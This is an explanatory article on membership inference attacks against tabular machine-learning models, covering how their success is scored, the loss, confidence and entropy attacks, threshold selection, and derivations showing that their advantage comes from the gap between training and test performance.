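# Metric-based membership inference attacks: their dependence on overfitting and what that means for privacy tests of tabular models

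## What is membership inference, and how is its success measured?

A membership inference attack tries to find out whether a particular record was in the data used to train a machine learning model. Usually, the attacker already has the record, sends it to the model and studies the output. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) presented the first such attacks on machine learning models. Developers now also use these attacks to test the privacy of their own models, and treat a low success rate as a good sign. The attacks that need the least computation use a single number from the model's output, and they get most of their success from overfitting, the tendency of a model to do better on its training records than on new ones. A low success rate on such an attack may therefore mean only that the model does not overfit much.

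### Why membership can be a secret

DARE UK's *Green Paper* (2022), written for the secure facilities in which British researchers analyse sensitive records, gives an example in which hospital researchers train a model to predict whether a certain cancer drug will help a patient. Each row of the training table describes one patient, with columns for diabetes, asthma, weight, blood pressure, smoking, age and whether the treatment worked. The researchers publish the model, unaware that one row belongs to a well-known local Member of Parliament. Anyone can look up that the MP is 62, overweight, diabetic and asthmatic, smokes, and has slightly high blood pressure, but nobody outside the hospital knows about the cancer. Because every patient in the table had cancer, an attacker who can establish that the MP's row was in the training data learns the diagnosis.

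The sensitive fact here comes from how the hospital chose its patients and need not appear in any column. The same attack can therefore be minor against one model and serious against another. *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, rates the risk as lower when the training data cover many people from the general population, and as potentially serious when they cover, for example, patients with dementia or HIV.

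Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, think that researchers exaggerate the danger. If the training data are only a sample of the population, somebody else may share the attributes that the attacker knows, so the person concerned can plausibly deny having been in the data. If the data cover everyone, membership is not a secret. This is a good argument that attackers will seldom be certain, but a weaker one that they will do no harm, as another of DARE UK's cases shows. A recruitment agency obtains a model that predicts insolvency among drug users. The agency notices that the model returns a probability close to 75% or 25% for people who took part in the study, and about 50% for everyone else. It stops interviewing applicants whose probability is near 75% or 25%. A few mistaken rejections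 do not matter to the agency. DARE UK's team invented both cases, but supported them by training models on synthetic data and attacking them.

### The membership game

To compare attacks, researchers turn the situation into a game with a score. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, set out a version that later authors have adapted. A challenger plays against an attacker:

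1. The challenger draws a training set at random from some population and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin and keeps the result secret.
3. On heads, the challenger picks a record at random from the training set (a member). On tails, the challenger draws a fresh record from the same population (a non-member).
4. The challenger hands over the record, including its true answer, and lets the attacker use the model. The attacker also knows what the population looks like.
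5. The attacker guesses "member" or "non-member" and wins if the guess is right.

Members and non-members come from the same population, so an attacker who looks only at the record and ignores the model wins half the time. Any success above that rate comes from information the model provides. Yeom and colleagues let the fresh record match a training record by chance, while *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) rules this out. The difference hardly matters in a large population.

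Two rates sum up how the attacker does over many rounds. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker calls members. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly calls members. The membership advantage is the difference between them:

advantage = TPR − FPR

An attacker who answers "member" every time has a TPR and an FPR of 100%, so their advantage is 0. A perfect attack has an advantage of 1, or 100 percentage points.

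When a fair coin decides whether each round uses a member or a non-member, the attacker's advantage, TPR − FPR, equals twice its accuracy minus one. The attacker is right in a share TPR of the member rounds and a share 1 − FPR of the non-member rounds, so its accuracy is ½·TPR + ½·(1 − FPR). An attack that is right 55% of the time therefore has an advantage of 10 percentage points. This relationship holds only when members and non-members are equally likely. With nine non-members for every member, an attacker who always answers "non-member" is right 90% of the time but has an advantage of zero.

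### Loss, confidence and overfitting

Attackers can win the game because models tend to behave differently on members than on non-members. The table below shows made-up numbers for four patients and a cancer-drug model, which takes each patient's first three attributes and returns a probability that the treatment will work.

| Patient | Diabetes | Smoker | Age | Treatment worked? | In training data? | Model's probability of success | Confidence | Loss |
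|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 62 | Yes | Yes | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B | Yes | No | 83 | No | Yes | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| C | No | Yes | 58 | Yes | No | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| D | Yes | No | 71 | No | No | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.61 |

Confidence is the highest probability that the model assigns to any outcome, whether or not that outcome is the true one. Loss measures how far the model's output is from the truth. For a classifier, which chooses among categories, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true category. Confidence and loss can both be high, as they are for patient D. The model gave success a probability of 80%, but the treatment failed. The confidence is therefore 0.80, higher than for patient C, whose outcome the model predicted correctly. The loss is the largest in the table because the model gave the true outcome a probability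 of only 20%. A regression model predicts a quantity, such as days in hospital. Its usual loss is the squared difference between prediction and truth, and it need not output any confidence.

The model in the table overfits. It is right about both training patients but only one of the two new ones, an accuracy gap of 50 percentage points. Its average loss is 0.08 on the training patients and 0.98 on the new ones, a loss gap of 0.90. Both gaps are forms of the generalisation gap, the difference between average performance on training data and on new data. According to the ICO, overfitting can arise when a model has too many features, too few examples, or both, which in tabular data means too many columns for the number of rows.

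A model can have a loss gap without an accuracy gap. For example, it can classify new records as accurately as training records but give the true outcome a probability of 99% on the training records and 70% on the new ones. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) points to models in earlier attack research whose accuracy gap looked small although their loss on new data was many times their loss on training data. There is no agreed threshold for overfitting. The paper counts a model as non-overfitted up to an accuracy gap of 10 points, a limit it calls permissive. A well-generalised model in the stricter sense has a gap close to zero.

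A metric-based attack computes one score of this kind, such as loss or confidence, and compares it with a threshold, much as the recruitment agency did. Other attacks first train their own models on similar data. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on tabular models by Pêra, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), explains that shadow models imitate the target model, while reference models indicate what output to expect for a particular record with and without that record in the training data. The likelihood-ratio attack LiRA uses reference models.

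### One threshold or all of them

TPR, FPR and advantage depend on the attacker's threshold, and loosening it raises both TPR and FPR. Plotting TPR against FPR for every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under that curve (AUC) summarises the attack's performance across all thresholds. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. DARE UK interprets it as the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member.

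The AUC averages over all records, so it can fail to reveal a leak that affects only a few. An example from DARE UK's team has 100 members and 100 non-members. Suppose an attack gives ten members a score of 1, ten non-members a score of 0, and everyone else a random score in between. The attacker can identify those ten members with no risk of error, but the AUC is only about 0.595. Random scores on 200 rows can give an AUC anywhere between 0.38 and 0.62, so a tester looking at the AUC alone could mistake the result for noise.

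Carlini and colleagues make the same criticism of accuracy. They compare an attack that identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random for the rest with one that is right 50.05% of the time for any user. The two attacks have the same accuracy, and so the same advantage of 0.1 percentage points, even though the first exposes real people and the second is useless. They therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1%, which measures the share of members an attacker can find while wrongly flagging very few non-members.

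An attack's success at a low false positive rate (FPR) can differ sharply from its average success. When Carlini and colleagues thresholded the loss of an image classifier, the attack was right 60% of the time, an advantage of 20 points. Among the 1% of records with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time, and at an FPR of 0.1% it found no members. Measuring success at a low FPR also requires many test records. With 500 non-members, a single false positive makes the FPR 0.2%, so a small table has too few records to support a claim about 0.1%.

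### Precision and the prior

TPR and FPR describe how an attack treats people whose membership the tester knows. An attacker in the field has the opposite problem: given that the attack has flagged this person, how likely is it that the person really was in the data? The answer is the attack's precision, and it depends on the prior, the share of members among the records the attacker is asking about. Writing p for the prior,

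precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

An attack with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 50% has an advantage of 10 points. If half the records are members, its precision is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.25), or about 55%. If only one record in ten is a member, then out of 1,000 records the attack flags 60 of the 100 members and 450 of the 900 non-members. Its precision is then 60 / 510, or about 12%, compared with 10% for picking records at random.

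Much stronger attacks also have low precision when members are rare. DARE UK calculates that an attack with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% has a precision of 4% when the training set holds one person in a hundred. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a setting with 100 non-members for each member and an FPR of 1%, in which the advantage could be as high as 98 points while precision stays near one half.

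Researchers disagree about which prior is realistic. Jayaraman and colleagues consider an epidemic in which the training set is drawn from patients admitted to a hospital and the non-members are the rest of the city, so the prior is far below 50%. Jebreel and Sánchez evaluate attacks at priors of 10% or less for similar reasons. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) gives the counterexample of an attacker who knows that someone took part in one of two medical studies and wants to find out which, so a prior of about 50% is right. The prior depends on the attacker's situation, so somebody testing a model before release usually cannot know it. Carlini and colleagues therefore prefer TPR and FPR, from which anyone can calculate the precision for whatever prior seems plausible.

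For a given prior, precision depends only on the ratio of TPR to FPR. Jebreel and colleagues call an attack reliable if its precision is at least 95% at a prior of 10%, which requires a TPR at least 171 times the FPR. In the worked example, the TPR is 1.2 times the FPR. An attack with a TPR of 10.1% and an FPR of 0.1% would have the same advantage of 10 points, but its precision at a 10% prior would be about 92%.

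## How do metric-based attacks decide who was in the training data?

Metric-based attacks can use several different scores, because an overfitted model tends to make more accurate and more certain predictions on the records it was trained on. Pêra and colleagues used prediction correctness, loss, maximum confidence and modified entropy.

### The four scores

In the formulas below, p(true) is the probability the model gives to the record's true class, and p(i) is the probability it gives to class i.

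Prediction correctness is the crudest score. The attacker calls a record a member if the model predicts its class correctly, and a non-member otherwise. This rule has no adjustable threshold, so it produces one TPR and one FPR instead of a curve. This is why Pêra and colleagues report the advantage of their metric-based attacks rather than an AUC.

The loss attack comes from Yeom and colleagues:

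loss = −ln p(true); member if loss ≤ threshold

Yeom and colleagues also consider a cruder loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. With that loss, the attack is the same as the correctness attack. For a regression model, the attacker uses the distance between the prediction and the true value.

Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *ML-Leaks*, proposed an attack for people who do not know the true class, which they point out can be hard to obtain in biomedical settings:

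confidence = the largest p(i); member if confidence ≥ threshold

The recruitment agency in DARE UK's example could not know whether an applicant would become insolvent, so it looked only at the model's confidence. That confidence is 75% whether the predicted probability of insolvency is 75% or 25%.

The word "confidence" causes some confusion in this literature. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (Song and Mittal, 2020) uses it for p(true), so its "confidence attack" is the same as the loss attack. For example, a loss of at most 0.20 corresponds to a p(true) of at least 82%.

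The fourth score, modified entropy, is Song and Mittal's own:

modified entropy = −(1 − p(true)) · ln p(true) − Σ p(i) · ln(1 − p(i)); member if modified entropy ≤ threshold

The sum runs over all the wrong classes.

| Attack | What the attacker needs from the model | Does the attacker need the true class? |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction correctness | Predicted class | Yes |
| Loss | Probability of the true class | Yes |
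| Maximum confidence | Highest probability | No |
| Modified entropy | All probabilities | Yes |

An outsider who doesn't know a person's true class can run only the maximum-confidence attack. Some outsiders do know the true class of the person they are asking about. Pêra and colleagues' claim that metric-based attacks cannot target a model hosted as an online service, because the attacker would need true labels, is therefore too broad. Someone testing their own model before release has all the labels and can run all four attacks.

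The attacks also differ in how much of the model's output they use, which matters when a developer tries to hide some of it. MemGuard is a defence that adds noise to the model's probabilities without changing the predicted class. Its developers used neural networks to attack a defended model that predicted a patient's main procedure from Texas100, a table of Texas hospital records. They reported an accuracy of 50.3%, about the same as guessing. When Song and Mittal attacked such a model with the correctness rule, they were right 74.2% of the time, exactly as often as without the defence. MemGuard had no effect because the only output the rule uses is the predicted class.

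### Why plain entropy fails on a confident mistake

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

entropy = −Σ p(i) · ln p(i)

The sum runs over all classes. Entropy is 0 when the model gives one class all the probability, and largest when it gives every class the same probability. An attacker could assume that a model makes more confident predictions on records it was trained on, and call a record a member if the entropy of its prediction is low.

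Entropy does not depend on which class is correct. It is 0 whether the model gives a probability of 1 to the right class or the wrong one. The attacker would call the record a member in both cases, although an overfitted model seldom makes confident mistakes on its training data.

Song and Mittal wanted a score that always falls as the probability of the true class rises, and always rises with the probability of any wrong class. The terms of ordinary entropy do neither, because −p · ln p rises from 0 at p = 0 and then falls back to 0 at p = 1. They replaced the term for the true class with −(1 − p) · ln p, which always falls as p rises, and the terms for the wrong classes with −p · ln(1 − p), which always rise. The resulting score is 0 for a completely confident right answer and infinite for a completely confident wrong one.

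How much modified entropy helps depends on the model. On Location30, a table of places people had visited, the attack's accuracy rose from 61.6% with plain entropy to 78.1% with modified entropy. On Purchase100, a table of shopping records, it rose only from 65.7% to 67.1%. The Location30 model was wrong on 39% of new records and the Purchase100 model on 19%, so the Location30 model probably made more of the confident mistakes that mislead plain entropy.

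Modified entropy adds little to the loss attack. On the undefended Texas100 model, the loss attack was right 67.8% of the time and modified entropy 67.7%. With only two classes, the two attacks are identical, so a tester gains nothing by running both on a yes/no model. The single wrong class has probability 1 − p(true), so the modified entropy formula simplifies to −2 · (1 − p(true)) · ln p(true), which depends only on p(true) and falls as p(true) rises. Modified entropy therefore ranks records in the same order as loss, and every threshold on one has an equivalent threshold on the other.

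### Three patients, four attacks

Suppose a model predicts whether a patient will recover, remain stable or decline. Patient E was in the training data, and patients F and G were not. All three recovered. Each metric has its own threshold for guessing that a patient was in the training data: at most 0.20 for loss, at least 0.80 for confidence, at most 0.50 for plain entropy and at most 0.10 for modified entropy. The numbers and thresholds are made up.

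| | Patient E (member) | Patient F (non-member) | Patient G (non-member) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of recovery / stable / decline | 0.90 / 0.06 / 0.04 | 0.03 / 0.95 / 0.02 | 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 |
| Prediction correctness | Right: member | Wrong: non-member | Right: **member** |
| Loss | 0.11: member | 3.51: non-member | 0.51: non-member |
| Maximum confidence | 0.90: member | 0.95: **member** | 0.60: non-member |
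| Plain entropy | 0.39: member | 0.23: **member** | 0.90: non-member |
| Modified entropy | 0.016: member | 6.25: non-member | 0.32: non-member |

The mistaken decisions are in bold. Patient E's modified entropy is 0.10 × 0.105 for the true class plus 0.06 × 0.062 and 0.04 × 0.041 for the other two, a total of 0.016. Patient F's is 0.97 × 3.51 for the true class plus 0.95 × 3.00 for the wrong class that the model predicted, a total of 6.25.

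The model was confident but wrong about patient F. Plain entropy is lower for F than for E, so any entropy threshold that flags E, the real member, also flags F. Maximum confidence has the same weakness, and an attacker who does not know the true class cannot correct for it. Patient G shows the limit of the correctness rule. The model's best guess for G was right but made with low confidence, and the rule treats it the same as a confident right answer.

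### Where the threshold comes from

The thresholds in the example were picked to suit it. A real attacker has to find a threshold, and which one they use can matter as much as which score they use.

Yeom and colleagues set the threshold at the model's average loss on its training data, which developers often publish, and classify a record as a member if its loss is lower. The attacker then needs only one query per record. In the earlier table of four patients, the average training loss was 0.08, so this attacker would catch patient A, with a loss of 0.05, and miss patient B, with 0.11. On real image classifiers, more than 99% of members fell below the threshold, which can happen only if a few training records with a very high loss pull the average up.

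But the rule does nothing to limit false positives. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, 87.4% of the flagged records were members, compared with more than 99% for the attack by Shokri and colleagues, which needs many shadow models. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that models classify easily, the figure was 50.5%. Since half the records were members, that works out to a false positive rate of about 97%, so the attack labeled nearly every record a member.

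For regression, Yeom and colleagues assume that errors follow a bell curve, with a larger standard deviation for non-members than for members. The best threshold is the error size at which the two curves cross. If a model's predictions of days in hospital have errors with a standard deviation of 2 days on training patients and 4 days on new ones, the curves cross at about 2.7 days, and the attacker calls anyone with a smaller error a member. If the developer has published only the training figure, the attacker uses that as the threshold, here 2 days. In tests on linear and tree models, this threshold sometimes did better than the calculated one. The real training errors were clustered more tightly around zero than a bell curve would be, so a stricter threshold worked better.

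Salem and colleagues need neither the training loss nor any data from the population. They generate 1,000 random records, send them to the model and treat them as stand-ins for non-members. They set the threshold at a high percentile of the model's confidence on these records. Setting it at the top 10% worked well for most of their datasets. If the random records behave like non-members, this gives an FPR of about 10%. A single fixed threshold, such as 50% confidence, did not work across datasets.

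This method works poorly for some tables. For tables of yes/no columns, Salem and colleagues set each value by a coin flip. On a table with 600 products, this produces shoppers who have each bought about 300 of them and may not resemble any real customer. They could not apply the method to Adult, a table of census records, because it was not clear what range the columns should have. They suggested collecting real people's records from the internet instead, but did not try it. The attack also did poorly on one of their shopping tables.

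An attacker can choose the threshold using a shadow model, which they train on similar data so that they know its members and non-members. They pick the threshold that best separates the two groups and apply it to the target model. Computing the score still requires no additional model, but choosing the threshold now requires training one. Jebreel and colleagues rate the computational demands of Yeom's and Salem's threshold attacks as low and those of Song and Mittal's version, which uses one shadow model, as moderate.

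Song and Mittal also use the shadow model to set a separate threshold for each class. A model's confidence may be much higher on common classes than on rare ones, so a threshold that suits one class may be far too strict for another. On the undefended Texas100 model, separate thresholds raised the accuracy of the loss attack from 64.7% to 67.8% and of modified entropy from 64.8% to 67.7%, a larger gain than switching between the two scores. But the method needs enough records of every class. The Texas100 model had 10,000 training records for 100 classes, an average of 100 per class, while a small table may have only a handful of records for a rare class.

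All these methods either aim for good average performance or target no particular false positive rate (FPR). An attacker who wants to limit how often non-members are labelled as members can instead fix the FPR in advance. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) describes a version of the loss attack in which the attacker sets the threshold on public data, which contains no members, so that only the chosen share of records has a loss below it.

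### Choosing the threshold with the answers in hand

Researchers often skip this step. They know which records the target model was trained on, so they choose the threshold that best separates members from non-members and report the result, which makes the attack look stronger than it is.

An outside attacker could not set a threshold using known members and non-members of the target model, because anyone with that list already has much of what the attack is supposed to find out. Jebreel and Sánchez call such a threshold optimistic and compare it with one taken from shadow models. When they ran LiRA with a target FPR of 0.001%, shadow thresholds and priors of 10% or less, precision often fell well below the near-perfect level needed for a confident claim about one person. Part of that drop comes from the lower prior, but they also found that thresholds transferred poorly from shadow models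 to the target.

*Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) reports more success. The researchers attacked ten simulated target models, averaged the thresholds that gave an FPR of 1%, and applied the average to the real targets, where the FPR was close to 1%. This is compatible with the earlier finding because an attacker can estimate the threshold for an FPR of 1%, where one non-member in a hundred is misclassified as a member, from a moderate amount of data. At an FPR of 0.001%, only one in 100,000 is misclassified, so a few extreme scores determine the threshold.

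Chance can also make a model appear to leak. Suppose a model leaks nothing, so the scores of 100 members and 100 non-members are random. A tester who tries every threshold and keeps the one with the largest TPR − FPR will still find an advantage of about 8 points on average, because some threshold will look good by chance. The average is about 13 points with 40 of each and below 1 point with 10,000 of each. Tables can easily be small enough for this to matter. The smallest one that Pêra and colleagues used has 318 patients, and their split leaves about 40 non-members for testing.

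A tester can remove the element of chance by choosing the threshold on some of the labelled records and measuring the advantage on the rest. This method still requires more knowledge than an outsider has, but that is acceptable if the aim is to measure how well the score could do with a well-placed threshold.

### One threshold for every record

The attacker applies the same threshold to every record, or at least to every record of the same class, regardless of how they choose it. Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, contrast such attacks with ones that adapt to each record's difficulty. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) notes that early attacks used a single threshold and that calibrating it to each record greatly improves them.

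Two more invented patients show how metric-based attacks can go wrong. Patient H is a typical case. The model gives H's true outcome a probability of 97% whether or not H was in the training data, so the loss is 0.03 either way. Patient J is unusual. Without J's record in the training data, the model gives J's true outcome a probability of 10%, a loss of 2.30. With the record, the model has partly memorised the case and gives a probability of 70%, a loss of 0.36.

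With the threshold of 0.20 from the earlier example, the attacker always calls H a member and never calls J one, even though H's loss is unrelated to membership and J's depends heavily on it. Raising the threshold to 0.40 would catch J, but it would also flag every new patient whose true outcome the model gives a probability of at least 67%.

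## Why does overfitting give these attacks their advantage?

Training adjusts a model to lower its loss on the training records. Part of what the model learns holds for the whole population, for example that older patients stay in hospital longer, and this lowers the loss on new records too. The rest is noise specific to the patients in the training data. If one patient stayed nine days instead of five because nobody could drive her home, a flexible model may predict a longer stay for anyone with her attributes. That lowers the loss on her record but usually makes predictions for new patients somewhat worse, because the next person like her will probably have a lift home.

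When an algorithm minimises training loss, the trained model's expected loss on its training records cannot exceed its expected loss on new records. Among all the models the algorithm could have produced, one has the lowest average loss on the population. The choice of that model does not depend on the training records, so its expected loss is the same on them as on new records. The trained model's training loss is no higher than that model's, because the algorithm minimised it, and its loss on new records is no lower, because no available model does better there. *Asymptotic Optimism of Random-Design Linear and Kernel Regression Models* (2025) gives the same result for procedures that minimise the loss. Algorithms that stop early minimise it only approximately, so the argument is also approximate for them.

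### How much of its own noise a record leaves behind

Statisticians studied this gap long before anyone used it for attacks, and they call it optimism. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, describe a classic theorem by Bradley Efron about squared loss. Keep the attributes of the n training patients as they are, but draw their outcomes afresh. On average, the loss on the fresh outcomes exceeds the training loss by

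gap = (2/n) · Σ covariance(outcome of record i, prediction for record i)

The sum runs over the training records. The covariance is large if the prediction for a patient tends to rise and fall with that patient's outcome. The proof expands the squares in both losses. All the terms cancel except the one that multiplies outcome by prediction. The fresh outcome, unlike the original one, had no influence on the prediction. The theorem makes no assumption about the type of model. A model whose predictions did not respond to the training outcomes would have no gap, but it would also have learned nothing from them.

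In linear regression, the effect on a single record has an exact formula, which Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, use as the starting point for their analysis:

error with the record in training = (1 − h) · error with the record left out

Here h is the record's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that is larger for patients with unusual attributes. If the model's prediction for a patient would be off by 5 days without that patient in the training data, and h is 0.1, training on the patient reduces the error to 4.5 days and the squared loss from 25 to 20.25. With h at 0.5, the error falls to 2.5 days and the loss to 6.25. The average leverage is the number of fitted coefficients divided by the number of rows, so it is 0.1 for a table with ten columns and 100 rows, and 0.01 if the table has 1,000 rows.

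### The correctness attack earns exactly the accuracy gap

An attacker can turn this difference into a guess even without seeing the loss, by using the correctness rule. Because the rule flags exactly those records that the model gets right,

TPR = training accuracy
FPR = accuracy on new records
advantage = TPR − FPR = training accuracy − accuracy on new records

The correctness rule guesses that a record is a member of the training set if the model classifies it correctly. Its advantage equals the gap between training and test accuracy, whatever the data or model. A classifier that is right about 95% of its training patients and 85% of new ones gives the attacker an advantage of 10 points. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* calls this rule the gap attack and gives its accuracy as ½ + gap/2 when half the records are members. The rule was right 74.2% of the time on Song and Mittal's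 Texas100 model, so that model must have had an accuracy gap of about 48 points.

Guessing "member" whenever the model's prediction is right is the best rule for an attacker who knows only whether each prediction is right. *Quantifying Membership Inference Vulnerability via Generalization Gap and Other Model Metrics* (2020) shows that such an attack is optimal for someone who knows only certain performance figures that are likely to be available. An attacker who sees only right or wrong has four possible rules that don't involve chance. Always guessing "member" and never guessing it both have an advantage of zero. Guessing "member" when the prediction is right has an advantage equal to the accuracy gap, and guessing it when the prediction is wrong has the negative of that advantage. Choosing among these rules at random gives a weighted average of their advantages, which cannot exceed the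 best of them.

### From the accuracy gap to the loss gap

The correctness rule ignores how confident the model was. Yeom and colleagues extend the result to any loss that stays between 0 and an upper limit B. Their attacker answers "non-member" with probability loss/B. If B is 4, the attacker gives that answer a quarter of the time for a record with a loss of 1, and always for a record with a loss of 4.

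The proof takes three steps:

1. For a randomly chosen member, the chance of the answer "non-member" is the average of loss/B over the training records, so TPR = 1 − (average training loss)/B.
2. For a randomly chosen non-member, it is the average of loss/B over new records, so FPR = 1 − (average loss on new records)/B.
3. Subtracting gives advantage = (average loss on new records − average training loss)/B = loss gap/B.

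If the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, B is 1 and the attack becomes the correctness rule. The loss gap is then the accuracy gap, so the theorem gives the identity above. Yeom and colleagues define the gap as an average over many possible training sets, but the same three steps also work for a single model.

The usual loss for classifiers, −ln p(true), grows without limit as p(true) approaches 0. It has an upper limit, B, if the model never gives any class a probability below some floor. With a floor of 1%, the limit B is −ln 0.01, or about 4.61. The loss gap for the four cancer patients in the first table was 0.90. If patients A and B are typical members and patients C and D are typical non-members, the attack has an advantage of 0.90/4.61, about 20 points. With a floor of 0.1%, the limit B would be 6.91 and the advantage only 13 points for the same four patients.

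The theorem also limits how much a model can overfit if it resists every attack. If no attack can have an advantage above a, then the theorem's attack can't either, so the loss gap is at most a·B. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) applies this to differential privacy, a property of training algorithms that limits how much any single record can change the model. Smaller values of its parameter ε make that limit stricter. If each candidate record has an even chance of being in the training set, the loss gap is at most B · (1 − e^(−ε)) / (1 + e^(−ε)). This is about 46% of B at ε = 1 and 5% of B at ε = 0.1, so a strong privacy guarantee also keeps the loss gap small.

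### A random threshold and the best one

Real attackers don't answer at random in proportion to the loss. They run the loss attack with a fixed threshold t, which later researchers, Jayaraman and colleagues among them, name after Yeom. Write F_members(t) for the share of members with a loss of at most t, and F_new(t) for the same share of new records. These are the cumulative distributions of the loss. The first is the TPR and the second is the FPR, so

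advantage at t = F_members(t) − F_new(t)

An average loss can be built up from the same ingredients. A record with a loss of 1.61 lies above every threshold from 0 to 1.61, so if we slide t from 0 to B and measure how long the record stays above it, we get back 1.61. Averaged over many records, this means that the average loss is the area under the curve 1 − F(t) between 0 and B. Textbooks often leave this formula to the exercises, as *Demystifying the Integrated Tail Probability Expectation Formula* (2019) points out. Subtracting the formula for members from the one for new records gives

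loss gap = ∫ (F_members(t) − F_new(t)) dt = ∫ (advantage at t) dt, with t running from 0 to B

The loss gap is therefore the advantage added up over all thresholds. For the four patients, whose losses are 0.05 and 0.11 (members) and 0.36 and 1.61 (non-members), the sum looks like this:

| Threshold between | TPR | FPR | Advantage | Width of range × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 0 |
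| 0.05 and 0.11 | 50% | 0% | 50 points | 0.027 |
| 0.11 and 0.36 | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 0.251 |
| 0.36 and 1.61 | 100% | 50% | 50 points | 0.626 |
| 1.61 and 4.61 | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.90, the loss gap. (The widths come from unrounded losses.)

The attack in the theorem is the ordinary loss attack with a threshold t drawn uniformly at random between 0 and B. It answers "non-member" when the loss exceeds t, which happens with probability loss/B. Its advantage is therefore the loss gap divided by B, which is also the loss attack's average advantage over all thresholds in that range.

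The best fixed threshold has at least the average advantage, which is loss gap/B. Here its advantage is 100 points, five times the average of 20. The two are equal only if every threshold has the same advantage, as with the loss that is always 0 or 1. This lower bound applies only to the best threshold, and an attacker who sets t at 0.03 has no advantage on these patients.

The best advantage is the largest vertical distance between the two cumulative curves. *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as the largest vertical distance between the curve of TPR against FPR and the diagonal that represents guessing. Statisticians call the largest distance between two cumulative curves, in either direction, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. In *Déjà Vu*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2018) used it to recognise whole groups of photographs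 by comparing a model's confidence on different collections. They needed only 500 photographs to distinguish training images from validation images of the same kind. Even a small difference between the curves can therefore reveal that a group of records was used in training, when it is little help in identifying any single record.

The loss gap sets a lower bound on the best advantage but does not determine it. Suppose a model has the same losses on members and new patients, except that it makes a confident mistake, with a loss of 10, on one new patient in a hundred. The loss gap is about 0.10, yet no threshold gives an advantage of more than 1 percentage point, because the other 99% of new patients look just like members. Suppose instead that every member has a loss of 0.01 and every new patient a loss of 0.05. The gap is only 0.04, but a threshold of 0.03 separates the two groups perfectly.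 So an attack can work better on one model than on another that overfits to a similar extent, as Rahmani and colleagues note.

### Regression with bell-curve errors

Squared loss in regression has no natural upper limit either, and its size depends on the units: a gap of 12 squared days is a gap of 6,912 squared hours. Yeom and colleagues therefore use the ratio

r = σ_new / σ_train

where σ_train and σ_new are the standard deviations of the model's errors on training data and on new data. Both bell curves are centred on zero, and the attacker knows both standard deviations.

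The attacker's cut-off is the error size e at which the two curves cross, because smaller errors are more likely for a member and larger ones for a non-member. At that point

(1/σ_train) · exp(−e² / 2σ_train²) = (1/σ_new) · exp(−e² / 2σ_new²)

Taking logarithms and collecting terms gives ln r = (r² − 1) · e² / 2σ_new², and hence

e = σ_new · √(2 ln r / (r² − 1))

No other cut-off gives a larger advantage. Moving it outwards would add more non-members than members to the records labelled as members, and moving it inwards would remove more members than non-members. *Parameters or Privacy* (2022) proves more generally that the attack with the largest possible advantage always compares how likely the model's output is if the record was a member with how likely it is if not.

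It remains to count the records inside the cut-off. The share of a bell curve with standard deviation σ that lies within a distance e of its centre is erf(e / (σ√2)), where erf is the error function found in most statistical software. Inserting the crossing point for members and for new records gives the TPR and the FPR, and their difference is

advantage = erf(r · √(ln r / (r² − 1))) − erf(√(ln r / (r² − 1)))

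The advantage depends only on r. In the earlier example, with standard deviations of 2 days and 4 days, r is 2. The cut-off of 2.7 days labels 82.6% of the training patients and 50.3% of the new ones as members, an advantage of 32 points. The table shows how the advantage falls as the two standard deviations approach each other.

| r | Average squared loss on new data, relative to training data | TPR | FPR | Advantage |
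|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 times | 93.3% | 28.6% | 64.7 points |
| 3 | 9 times | 88.4% | 40.0% | 48.4 points |
| 2 | 4 times | 82.6% | 50.3% | 32.3 points |
| 1.5 | 2.25 times | 77.3% | 57.9% | 19.4 points |
| 1.2 | 1.44 times | 72.5% | 63.7% | 8.8 points |
| 1.1 | 1.21 times | 70.5% | 65.9% | 4.6 points |
| 1.05 | 1.10 times | 69.4% | 67.1% | 2.4 points |
| 1.01 | 1.02 times | 68.5% | 68.0% | 0.5 points |
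| 1 | the same | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0 |

The bottom row is a limit, since identical curves never cross at a single point. As r approaches 1, ln r / (r² − 1) approaches ½ and the cut-off approaches one standard deviation, which contains 68.3% of any bell curve. Close to that limit, the two arguments of erf differ by about (r − 1)/√2, and the slope of erf there is (2/√π) · e^(−½). Multiplying them gives

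advantage ≈ √(2/π) · e^(−½) · (r − 1) ≈ 0.48 · (r − 1)

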